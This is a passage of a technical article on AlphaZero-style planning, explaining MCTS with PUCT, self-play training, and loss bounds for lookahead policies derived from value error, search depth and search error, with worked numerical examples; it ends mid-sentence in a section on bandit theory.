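# AlphaZero-style planning with learned value functions: what is guaranteed about the policy it produces

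## AlphaZero-style planning and the guarantees one can ask of it

In AlphaZero-style planning, a program chooses actions by searching through possible futures and using a neural network to estimate how good the positions in them are. DeepMind developed the method for the board game Go and later extended it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Atari video games. The first such program, AlphaGo, beat the European Go champion in October 2015, and its successors reached superhuman strength in all three board games by the end of 2017.

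Strong results show how well a program has played so far, but a guarantee requires a theorem that some measure of its play stays within a known limit, under stated assumptions about the network and the search. Several such theorems exist, and they limit different measures of play.

### The decision problem and the Bellman operator

Most of the theorems describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Its value in a state is the expected total reward from there on, where a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its size:

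V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The loss of a policy π is the largest difference V*(s) − V^π(s) over all states s. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) uses this standard form. A game with an opponent fits this form if one treats the opponent's replies as part of the environment. Go and chess programs instead assume best play on both sides, so they alternate between maximizing over one player's moves and minimizing over the other's.

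The Bellman operator T takes any guess V at the values and returns a new guess by looking one step ahead:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summing over next states s′.

If γ is below 1, V* is the only function that T leaves unchanged.

Consider an MDP with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In B, the only action gives a reward of 2 and stays in B, so B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. In A, one action gives a reward of 1 and stays in A, and the other gives no reward and leads to B. Staying forever is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so A is worth 18. Suppose a network's estimates are 18 for A, which is correct, and 30 for B, which is 10 too high. One application of T gives B the value 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 and gives A the larger of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 and 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both estimates are now 9 too high. A second application gives 28.1 for B and 26.1 for A,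 both 8.1 too high. Each application multiplied the largest error by 0.9, from 10 to 9 to 8.1.

The same argument works in every MDP. Compare TV̂, where V̂ is the network's learned value, with TV*, which equals V*. For any one action the rewards cancel, and what remains is γ times an average of the errors at the next states. An average cannot exceed the largest error. Taking the maximum over actions does not widen the difference, because two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between matching terms. Hence

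max over s of |(TV̂)(s) − V*(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V̂(s) − V*(s)|.

An exhaustive search to depth H applies T H times and so multiplies the bound on the error by γ^H.

In the example, the estimate for A was correct at first and became wrong because the error at B spread to it. The guarantee is that the largest error across all states shrinks, not that the error at each state does. This shrinkage is slow when γ is close to 1. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used γ = 0.997 for Atari games, where a search five steps deep reduces the error bound by about 1.5 per cent and halving it takes 231 steps. For board games they set γ = 1, and then the operator does not shrink the bound at all. Lookahead in Go or chess still helps when it reaches finished games, which the rules score exactly, or positions that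 the network evaluates more accurately than the current one.

### One simulation of the search

Exhaustive search is infeasible in these games. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead grows a small part of the tree through repeated simulations and runs more of them through promising moves. Each simulation is one pass from the current position, the root of the tree, down to a leaf.

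For a position s, the network outputs a prior, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a single number v, the learned value V̂(s). For every move a at every position s in the tree, the program stores the prior P(s, a), a visit count N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the simulations that went through that move.

Each simulation begins with selection. From the root downwards, the program takes the move with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). The second term is a bonus, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, wrote as

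U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), summing over all moves b at s.

This selection rule is called PUCT. Q favours moves that have done well so far. P directs the early simulations to moves to which the network assigns a high prior probability. The square root grows with the total number of visits to the position, so a move's bonus rises slowly while the search tries other moves, and the denominator reduces the bonus each time the search tries that move. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus against Q. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced c with an expression that grows with the logarithm of the visits, but with their constants it rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

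Take c = 1 and a root with three moves, which have had 16 visits between them:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| y | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| z | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The next simulation goes to z, the move with the lowest prior, because z has not been visited yet. If the network values the resulting position at −0.5, the total for z drops to −0.29. As long as x keeps its average of 0.10, the rule cannot select z again until the moves at the root have had more than 144 visits in total. A program that runs 100 simulations per move would therefore not revisit z, and could not correct the −0.5 if it was wrong.

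When selection reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, a step called expansion. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program stores a prior for each move and sets the move's visit count and average value to zero. If the game is over at that position, AlphaZero uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's evaluation.

The simulation ends with backup, in which the program goes back up the path, adds 1 to each visit count and includes v in each average. In a two-player game the sign of v alternates from level to level, because a position good for one player is bad for the other. For tasks with rewards along the way, Schrittwieser and colleagues back up the discounted rewards on the path plus v, discounted by the number of steps to the leaf. They also rescale Q to lie between 0 and 1, because the bonus is limited in size and Atari scores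 can be arbitrarily large.

The two-state argument does not carry over directly to MCTS, partly because MCTS backs up an average where the Bellman operator takes a maximum. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argued in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a network's errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, whereas a search that takes maxima carries the biggest error up to the root. This is plausible, but they did not prove it, and it depends on the errors pointing in different directions. A network that misevaluates one kind of position may err in the same direction across most of a subtree. The average also includes simulations of inferior moves, so it lags behind the value of best play until the visits concentrate on the best moves.

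### From visit counts to a move

After the last simulation the program chooses by visits, not by Q. It gives each move at the root the probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ),

where τ is a temperature. With 600, 150 and 50 visits, τ = 1 gives the three moves probabilities of 75, 19 and 6 per cent. At τ = 0.5 the leading move gets 94 per cent, and as τ approaches 0 it gets everything. Visits are a more cautious criterion than averages, because a move can have a high average after two lucky simulations but collects many visits only if it holds up.

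The settings differ between training and competition. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used a temperature of τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the positions, and a temperature near 0 after that. It also mixed random noise into the prior at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any move. In its matches, AlphaZero played the most visited move. A trained system therefore contains at least three policies, and a bound on the loss of one does not bound the loss of the others: the prior used on its own, the noisy search that produced the training games, and the search used in matches.

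### How search results train the network

The program plays games against itself and stores three items for each position: the position s, the search probabilities π, and the final result z from the point of view of the player to move, −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards those of the search. The third, with a small constant k, discourages large weights. The new network guides the search in the next games, which provide the data for the next round of training. AlphaGo Zero's first run took about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move.

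The value term trains v to predict z, the result of games between copies of the current program, so v estimates the value of the program's own play, including its noise. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they would ideally know the value under perfect play, but in practice estimated the value under their strongest policy. This matters when applying a theorem, because many bounds use the value error ε_v, the largest gap between V̂ and V* over all states. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still have a large ε_v if the policy that generated the data was far from optimal.

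The family's four programs vary this scheme. AlphaGo learned first from human expert games, had separate networks for moves and values, and averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from the leaf. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the playouts and used one network for both outputs. It let a new network generate games only after that network won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game test. AlphaZero instead updated a single network continually, allowed for draws, and applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi. In 2019, MuZero replaced the game's rules inside the search with a learned model, which extended the method to Atari games.

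The AlphaZero algorithm is general, but each trained network is specific to one game, so ε_v has to be estimated again for each new network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Four claims under the name of a guarantee

People often conflate four claims about these systems, none of which implies another. In the table, π is the policy that the search produces and p is the network's prior used as a policy on its own.

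| Claim | In symbols | It can hold while |
|---|---|---|
| The root value estimate converges | estimate of V*(s) → V*(s) as the number of simulations n grows | the chosen move is a blunder |
| The chosen policy is near optimal | V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state | the network alone plays slightly better |
| Search is no worse than the network alone | V^π(s) ≥ V^p(s) in every state | both play badly |
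| Repeated training converges | policies or values settle as training rounds accumulate | they settle on something poor |

Convergence of the root estimate has been studied longest. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, a form of MCTS that selects actions by average value plus a bonus for rarely tried actions, and argued that its estimate converges to the optimal value. The AlphaGo and MuZero papers both cite that result. Shah and colleagues found the proof incomplete and supplied one for a search with a different bonus. They showed that if the leaf values are off by at most ε₀, the root estimate after n simulations is off by at most δε₀, for some δ below 1, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. PUCT's bonus is similar to theirs but not the same, and their theorem covers only the value of the root, not the choice of move.

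A search can estimate the value of the root accurately and still choose a losing move. Suppose the root has two moves, where the left one wins the game (+1) and the right one loses it (−1), but the network swaps their values. The search looks only one move ahead, so it relies entirely on these two evaluations. Almost every simulation goes to the right, and the average at the root approaches +1, which is the correct value because the player can win by moving left. The program then plays the right move and loses. The error of the root estimate tends to zero, yet the move played is worth 2 less than the best move, the largest shortfall this game allows. Further simulations only make the program more likely to play the losing move.

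Sufficiently accurate estimates for each move would have prevented this. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best move and the best move of lower value. A program that picks the move with the highest estimate chooses correctly whenever every estimate at the root is off by less than half the gap. In the example the gap is 2, so each estimate would have to be off by less than 1, but both are off by 2.

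Most people who ask for a guarantee want the policy to be near-optimal, which requires more than one good choice at one root. V^π counts everything the program does afterwards, including in positions it reaches only through its own mistakes. Near-optimality bounds therefore start with the value error, shrunk by a factor of γ^H, and then add up the shortfalls of all later moves.

Someone who already trusts the network may want only a weaker guarantee, that search does no harm. Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo Zero's search a "powerful policy improvement operator" because it usually selects much stronger moves than the raw network. The term has a stricter meaning in theory. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) defines an improvement operator as one that takes a policy and its exact value function and returns a policy whose value is at least as high for every state and action.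 AlphaGo Zero's search uses learned approximate values, and the claim that it usually selects much stronger moves allows for exceptions.

Exceptions occur mainly when simulations are few compared with the number of actions. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, reported that performance then drops considerably, and they described AlphaZero's search heuristics as "only partially understood". However, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 actions, and it still learned an effective policy, though it did better with more simulations.

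Whether training converges depends on the whole loop of search and learning. Policy iteration, which alternates exact evaluation of a policy with exact improvement, reaches an optimal policy in a finite MDP after a finite number of rounds. Silver and Barreto present AlphaZero as a relative of this procedure, but AlphaZero performs neither step exactly, because the network only approximates the search results and learns only from the positions that happened to arise. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly in training, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect. This is encouraging, but it was observed only in particular runs. Shah and colleagues proved a convergence result for MCTS in a training loop that replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates a state's value from similar stored states.

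### What the original papers measured

The papers that introduced AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero reported playing strength and gave no bound on the policy's loss. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, and its network scored 3,055 without it. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the board games and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

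These figures average over the positions that arose against particular opponents. Loss is defined at the worst state and against the best possible play, so even a perfect record would not give an upper bound on it. A match can still show that the loss is above zero. AlphaZero lost 8 of its 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, five with one colour and three with the other. Under perfect play, the starting position of shogi is worth at least a draw to one of the two sides, so in at least three of those games AlphaZero started with a draw or better and lost, either by making a losing move or by resigning too soon.

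The papers' closest measure of value error is the network's accuracy in predicting game results. AlphaGo Zero's mean squared error on professional human games was 0.177, while predicting even odds for every game would give an error of 0.25. Part of AlphaGo Zero's error is unavoidable because human players blunder later in the game. The rest is an average over professional games, and it does not limit how wrong the network can be about any single position.

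## Bounding the policy's loss from value error and search depth

The best-known bound on a policy's loss applies to a program that looks one step ahead and relies on the learned value V̂ for everything after that. Deeper search reduces to this case. For now, we assume an exhaustive search, which compares all plans of H steps using the true rewards and transition probabilities. In a task with chance events, a plan specifies an action for each state that may arise.

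### The one-step bound

A policy is greedy for V̂ if in each state it takes the action with the largest r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′). Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if V̂ is within ε_v of V* in every state, the greedy policy's loss is at most 2γε_v/(1 − γ). They tightened a bound from Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook by a factor of γ.

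The proof uses Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions. Let z be the state where the greedy policy π has its largest loss, L. Let a be an optimal action in z and b the action that π takes there.

1. Since π is greedy, b scores at least as high as a under V̂:
r(z, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | z, a) V̂(s′) ≤ r(z, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | z, b) V̂(s′).
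2. Replacing V̂ with V* changes each side by at most γε_v. The left side becomes V*(z) and the right side Q*(z, b), so
V*(z) − Q*(z, b) ≤ 2γε_v.
3. The loss at z consists of what b gives up immediately and what π loses later:
L = [V*(z) − Q*(z, b)] + γ Σ P(s′ | z, b) [V*(s′) − V^π(s′)].
4. The first part is at most 2γε_v. The second is at most γL, because no state has a loss above L. Hence L ≤ 2γε_v + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε_v/(1 − γ).

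The factor 2 arises because V̂ may undervalue the states after the optimal action and overvalue those after another action. The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because the program may make this mistake at every step. If a network estimates action values directly, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate without lookahead, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in those estimates.

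### Looking H steps ahead

A search to depth H scores each action by the highest expected total of any H-step plan that begins with it. The total is the sum of the plan's discounted rewards plus γ^H V̂(s_H), where s_H is the state in which the plan ends. The lookahead policy takes the action with the highest score.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that this policy is also a one-step greedy policy. After the first action, H − 1 steps of the plan remain, and the value of the best way to complete them is what H − 1 applications of the Bellman operator T compute. The lookahead policy is therefore greedy for T^(H−1)V̂. Each application of T multiplies the bound on the largest error by γ, so T^(H−1)V̂ is within γ^(H−1)ε_v of V*. Putting this error into the one-step bound gives

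loss ≤ 2γ · γ^(H−1)ε_v / (1 − γ) = 2γ^H ε_v / (1 − γ).

Now drop the assumption that the search is exhaustive, and suppose that the action it chooses may score up to ε_s less than the best one. Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, represent imperfect search in this way, with one limit for all states. Line 1 of the proof then holds only up to ε_s, and line 2 becomes V*(z) − Q*(z, b) ≤ 2γ^H ε_v + ε_s. The other two lines work as before, so

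loss ≤ (2γ^H ε_v + ε_s) / (1 − γ).

Greater depth shrinks the first term but does not directly reduce the second. Discounting reduces the effect of an error in V̂ because the error is in the value of a state H steps away, but it does not reduce the search error, which affects the action taken now. A deeper tree also takes more work to search, so with a fixed number of simulations, ε_s may grow with H. The formula does not determine how large ε_s is for MCTS.

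### The bound in numbers

If γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, a policy's value and its loss are each at most 100. If the value error ε_v is 1, which is 1 per cent of this range, the bound on the policy's loss with exhaustive search to depth H is 200 × 0.99^H.

At depth 1 the bound is 198. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same figure in percentages: a 1 per cent value error leads to at most a 198 per cent error in policy value. It calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". With non-negative rewards, however, even the worst policy loses no more than 100 per cent, so the bound is vacuous until it drops below 100 at H = 69. It falls to 10 at H = 299.

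A search error ε_s of 0.1 adds 10 to the bound regardless of depth. To keep the total at 10, with each of the two terms contributing 5, the program needs a depth of 368 and an ε_s of at most 0.05.

A more accurate network can make up for a shallower search. Halving ε_v lowers the bound as much as searching 69 steps deeper. A program that has no learned value function and scores every leaf as 0 may have an ε_v of 100, in which case the bound is vacuous until H reaches 528.

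Exhaustive search to such depths is rarely possible. In a deterministic task with A actions per state, searching to depth H takes computation proportional to A^H (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*). With two actions, 69 steps already allow about 6 × 10^20 sequences. The paper proposes a method that computes each distinct state only once per time step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of reachable states. This makes deep search practical in a task with few states, but hardly in Go or chess.

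A policy with a small bound on its loss may still fail at the task. Singh and Yee give the example of a program designed only to reach a goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes 500 steps, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is about 0.007. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore loses only about 0.007, which would satisfy almost any bound on the loss.

### The bound is tight

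No tighter bound can be derived from ε_v, γ and H alone. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on planning for simulated robots, notes that the one-step bound holds with equality in some MDPs, and a two-state MDP is enough to show this.

In state A, the program can either stay, with a reward of −2γε_v, or move to state B, with a reward of 0. Once in B, it remains there and every reward is 0. Both states have an optimal value of 0, since the program can leave A without a penalty. Suppose V̂ is ε_v in A and −ε_v in B. Leaving then scores −γε_v, and staying scores the same, −2γε_v + γε_v. A program that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever. It receives −2γε_v at every step, so its loss is 2γε_v/(1 − γ), which equals the bound. If the penalty for staying were slightly smaller, the program would prefer to stay even without a tie, and its loss would be just below the bound.

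The deeper bound is tight too, though the example needs a third state. Let γ = 0.9, H = 2 and ε_v = 1. In A, staying costs 1.6, and leaving is free and leads to state E. From E the program moves to state F and remains there, with no further rewards. The optimal value is 0 everywhere. V̂ is correct in A, 1 too high in E and 1 too low in F. The search compares three plans:

| Plan from A | Rewards | State at the end | Score |
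|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | F | 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81 |
| Stay once, then leave | −1.6 | E | −1.6 + 0.81 × 1 = −0.79 |
| Stay twice | −3.04 | A | −3.04 + 0.81 × 0 = −3.04 |

The second plan scores higher, so the program stays. It then searches again from A, finds the same best plan, and stays again, so it never carries out the second half of the plan. Its loss is 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16, and the bound is 16.2. The same construction works at any depth with longer chains of states.

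### Carrying out the whole plan before searching again

If the program in this example carried out both steps of its plan, it would leave A after one step and lose only 1.6. In general, let it carry out all H steps before it searches again. Compared with optimal play, one plan gives up at most 2γ^H ε_v, by the reasoning of lines 1 and 2. The next plan begins H steps later, so whatever the program loses from then on counts γ^H times as much. Hence L ≤ 2γ^H ε_v + γ^H L, and

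loss ≤ 2γ^H ε_v / (1 − γ^H).

If each plan also falls short of the best plan by up to ε_s, the numerator becomes 2γ^H ε_v + ε_s. Because ε_s measures the shortfall over all H steps of the plan, it tests the search more strictly than judging only the first action would. If the program carries out k of the H steps, the denominator is 1 − γ^k, which covers both cases.

Some papers state the smaller bound for policies to which it does not apply. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* states it for a program that carries out only the first action and then searches again. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, have the same denominator in a theorem that also allows for search error and an inaccurate model. In the three-state example, the smaller bound is 1.62/0.19, or about 8.5, but the program that searches again at every step loses 16. A proof in *Blending MPC & Value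 Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fails for such a program at the step that assumes H steps of actual play earn the score of the best H-step plan. This is true if the program follows the plan but can be false if it keeps changing plans.

The difference matters when someone chooses a depth. For γ = 0.99, ε_v = 1 and no search error, the two bounds are:

| Depth H | Search again after every step | Carry out all H steps |
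|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 19 | 165 | 9.5 |
| 69 | 99.97 | 2.0 |
| 299 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A reader who used the wrong column would conclude that depth 19 guarantees a loss below 10, but the correct bound at that depth is vacuous. The middle column applies to AlphaZero and MuZero because they search before every move.

A program can also search at every step and keep most of the advantage. In their work on online planning, Efroni and colleagues divide the task into blocks of H steps and always search to the end of the current block, so the search looks only a few steps ahead near the end of a block. If the search is exhaustive, a new search to the same end point with the same V̂ finds nothing better than the rest of the old plan, so the program does not keep postponing as it did in the example. In a discounted task, the value error contributes 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ^H) to the bound, and a search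 error of ε_s at each step contributes ε_s/(1 − γ).

### Tasks without discounting

Board-game programs use γ = 1, and then 1 − γ is zero and the bound is infinite. A finite bound is still possible if the task ends after at most N decisions. Line 2 of the proof remains valid with γ = 1, so each decision gives up at most 2ε_v + ε_s compared with the best action in the same state. Adding these amounts over the whole task gives

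loss ≤ N(2ε_v + ε_s).

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound 2Nε_v, which assumes no search error, for one-step lookahead in a control system that corrects a drone's commands to avoid obstacles.

Without discounting, an error far ahead counts as much as one nearby, so the value-error term, 2Nε_v, no longer depends on the search depth H. Depth helps only when the search reaches the end of the task and no longer uses V̂. This happens at the last H decisions, which reduces the term to 2(N − H)ε_v.

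In a Go game of 150 moves, each player makes N = 75 decisions. Results are −1 or +1, so the largest possible loss is 2. Even if the search adds no error and the opponent's replies are treated as part of the environment, the bound 2Nε_v is below 2 only if ε_v is below 1/75, or about 0.013. The network would have to be that accurate at every position the search might use as a leaf.

### When the search picks an optimal action

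An error in a score often does no harm, because the best action still has the highest score, but the bounds so far assume that every error adds to the policy's loss. How large the errors in state s can be before the program chooses a worse action depends on the state's action gap, Δ(s).

With exhaustive search, each action's score is within γ^H ε_v of its true value Q*(s, a). The best action therefore scores at least V*(s) − γ^H ε_v, and any inferior action scores at most V*(s) − Δ(s) + γ^H ε_v. If

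2γ^H ε_v < Δ(s),

every inferior action scores less than the best one, and the search picks an optimal action. A search with error ε_s does so if 2γ^H ε_v + ε_s is below the gap. If the condition holds in every state, the policy's loss is zero.

This conclusion can be much stronger than the loss bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε_v = 1, the loss bound at depth 69 is 99.97, which is barely informative. But if every gap in the same task is at least 1, the lookahead policy at that depth is optimal.

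If the scoring rules exclude draws, every Go position is worth either +1 or −1 under best play by both sides. Wherever the choice of move matters, the gap is therefore 2, and exhaustive search plays perfectly if ε_v is below 1. This condition allows an error 75 times as large as the previous one. It is still demanding, because the network must predict the right winner at every leaf to keep its error below 1. In chess, a move can turn a win into a draw, so the gap can be 1 and ε_v must be below 1/2.

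Most tasks have some states with small gaps, where the condition fails. A wrong choice loses at least the gap and at most 2γ^H ε_v in value, so only states whose gap is no larger than 2γ^H ε_v contribute to the loss. The loss from a given starting state is at most 2γ^H ε_v times the expected number of visits to such states, with a visit after t steps weighted by γ^t. If these visits are rare, this bound is far smaller than the general one.

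### The largest error over all states

All these results use ε_v, the largest error of V̂, which a single misjudged state can make large. Training instead reduces an average, usually the squared error over the positions in the training data, so a low training error puts no limit on ε_v.

Autenrieb and colleagues report the mean and largest errors of a network that predicts the total cost of future corrections. On 100 test cases, with costs from an offline solver as the reference, these were 1.62 and 20.55. Each run has N = 90 steps, so if 20.55 were the largest error anywhere, the bound 2Nε_v for one-step lookahead would be 3,699. By comparison, a conventional controller without lookahead had an average cost of about 200. Using the mean error in the formula would give 292, but the theorem does not allow this.

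The requirement is stricter than the proof needs. V̂ matters only at the leaves of searches from states that the program can reach, so ε_v can be the largest error over those leaves. In a task that never ends, a constant error is also harmless, because it changes the value of every H-step plan equally and leaves the choice the same. The term 2ε_v can therefore be replaced by the difference between the highest and lowest values of V̂ − V*. In a game, this works only while no leaf is a finished game. The rules score finished games exactly, so a V̂ that is too high by a constant favours unfinished ones.

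Another difficulty is that computing ε_v requires knowing V*. Singh and Yee suggest using the Bellman residual δ, the largest difference between V̂ and TV̂ over all states, because ε_v is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, ε_v is at most 1, and the one-step loss bound is again 198.

Bounding the loss directly from δ gives a much tighter bound. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) gives the bound 2γ^k ε/(1 − γ) for a lookahead of k steps after value iteration, which applies T repeatedly. This has the same form as the bound above, but ε is here the largest change in the last round of value iteration, which the program can measure. The same reasoning for an arbitrary V̂ gives 2γ^(H−1)δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and one step of lookahead, this is 2 instead of 198. However, the residual is still a maximum over all states,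 and in a large task one can compute it only for a sample of them.

### Bounds based on average error

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare recommend measuring a value function's error in a way that reflects how well the resulting policy performs, since the user wants a good policy. Averaging the error over the relevant states would do this better than taking the maximum over all states, but which states are relevant depends on the policy.

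Consider one decision by exhaustive search. The chosen action falls short of the best one by at most γ^H times the sum of two average errors. One is the average of |V̂ − V*| over the leaves where H steps of optimal play would end, and the other is the average over the leaves where the chosen plan would end. Let m be the mean squared error on the training data. Suppose that, across the states the policy visits, no leaf is more than C times as likely in either of these two groups as it is in the training data. The average error over the leaves is then at most √(Cm), and the policy's loss, averaged over starting states, is at most

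2γ^H √(Cm) / (1 − γ).

The number C is called a concentrability coefficient. Rémi Munos published bounds of this type in 2003 for policy iteration with approximate values. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) bounds the average loss over one distribution of states using the errors in the greedy step under another, so it also has to relate the two distributions.

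If the root mean squared error in training is 0.1 and C is 100, √(Cm) is 1 and the bound equals the one for ε_v = 1. If C is 10,000, √(Cm) is 10. If optimal play leads to a leaf that never occurs in the training data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

In practice C is unknown, because nobody knows where optimal play would lead. The search also favours states with high V̂, so the leaves of the chosen plan tend to be states that the network overvalues. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives this as a reason why a greedy policy can perform badly even when the value function fits reasonably well.

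The sign of the errors also matters. A lemma in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) bounds the loss of a greedy policy in fixed-length tasks using the signed Bellman error, which is an action's estimated value minus the value that one step of lookahead gives it. The greedy policy's loss relative to any other policy is at most the expected total of these errors along its own path minus the expected total along the other policy's path. When the other policy is optimal, the bound rises with overestimates along the greedy policy's path and underestimates along the optimal path. Overestimates along the optimal path lower the bound because they draw the greedy policy towards that path.

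Another approach is to check each run afterwards. Autenrieb and colleagues propose a controller with a constraint that lets each step's cost exceed the predicted saving in future costs by at most a given allowance. The program records every violation. The intermediate predictions cancel when the steps are summed, so the total cost is at most the predicted cost at the start, minus the prediction at the end, plus the allowances and recorded violations. In one run this bound was 100.67. The actual cost was 93.6, and the conventional controller's was 218.0. Computing the bound requires neither V* nor ε_v, but it applies to a single run and is complete only when the run is over.

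### Lookahead as a Newton step

Programs often play much better than these bounds suggest. In a 2022 book on lessons from AlphaZero, Bertsekas offers an explanation based on Newton's method. The greedy policy's value V^π is the result of one Newton step from V̂ toward V*, the solution of V = TV. Newton's method replaces a curved function with its tangent at the current guess, then solves the resulting linear equation exactly. Here T is a maximum over policies, each of which gives a linear function of V. The greedy policy π attains the maximum at V̂, so its linear function serves as the tangent, and solving the equation for π alone gives V^π. With H steps of lookahead, the Newton step starts from T^(H−1)V̂.

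The two-state MDP from the introduction to the Bellman operator shows the difference. Its true values are 18 in A and 20 in B, and γ is 0.9. With estimates of 18 and 30, one application of T reduces the largest error only from 10 to 9. The greedy policy moves from A to B, which is optimal, so the Newton step reduces the error to 0. The loss bound for the same policy is 180, although no policy in this MDP can lose more than 8.

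A Newton step can also make things worse. If the estimates are changed to 21 for A and 20 for B, the largest error is 3. Staying in A then scores 1 + 0.9 × 21 = 19.9 and leaving scores 18, so the greedy policy stays forever and loses 8. The same happens with two or three steps of lookahead. At depth 4, the best score for staying falls to about 17.2, so the program leaves and its loss drops to zero. The loss bound declines smoothly, from 54 at depth 1 to 39 at depth 4, and drops below 8 only at depth 20.

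Bertsekas's account fits the sudden drop better than the bound does. Once T^(H−1)V̂ is close enough to V*, the tangent belongs to an optimal policy and the step gives the exact solution. In control problems with smooth costs and continuous actions, the loss falls more gradually. Near the solution, it is roughly proportional to the square of the value error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter but only halves the bound.

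It is hard to define "close enough" in general, but for a finite MDP the action-gap condition is sufficient. In the example, the only gap is 0.8, and 2 × 0.9^H × 3 falls below 0.8 at depth 20, where the loss bound also becomes informative. Success as early as depth 4 depends on the particular errors in V̂, and the Newton view gives no reason to expect it.

It also does not contradict the tightness of the bound, because the bound has to cover every MDP with the given error, while the Newton's method argument applies to one MDP as the error shrinks. In the first tightness example, the cost of staying was 2γε_v, so each value of ε_v had its own MDP. If one instead fixes the cost and makes the network more accurate, the loss soon drops to zero.

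Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points. One would expect such a gain from Bertsekas's account, but it is weak evidence for that account. The rating without search measures how well the network's prior plays, whereas the Newton step starts from the network's value estimates. A program could also gain as much simply because search finds short tactical sequences that the prior misses.

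## Adding the error of a finite number of simulations

The loss bound (2γ^H ε_v + ε_s)/(1 − γ) does not determine the search error ε_s of MCTS with n simulations. Bounding that error turned out to be harder than researchers first thought.

### Why a tree is harder than a bandit

The theory of MCTS grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among K slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. A standard strategy called UCB scores each arm by its average payout so far plus a bonus, and picks the arm with the highest score. The bonus is a constant times √(log t / s), where t is the total number of tries and s is the number of tries of that arm. UCB relies on an arm's payouts being independent. The chance that the average of s independent payouts misses the true mean by more than x shrinks exponentially in s·x², so a bonus that grows only as √(log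 t) is large enough.

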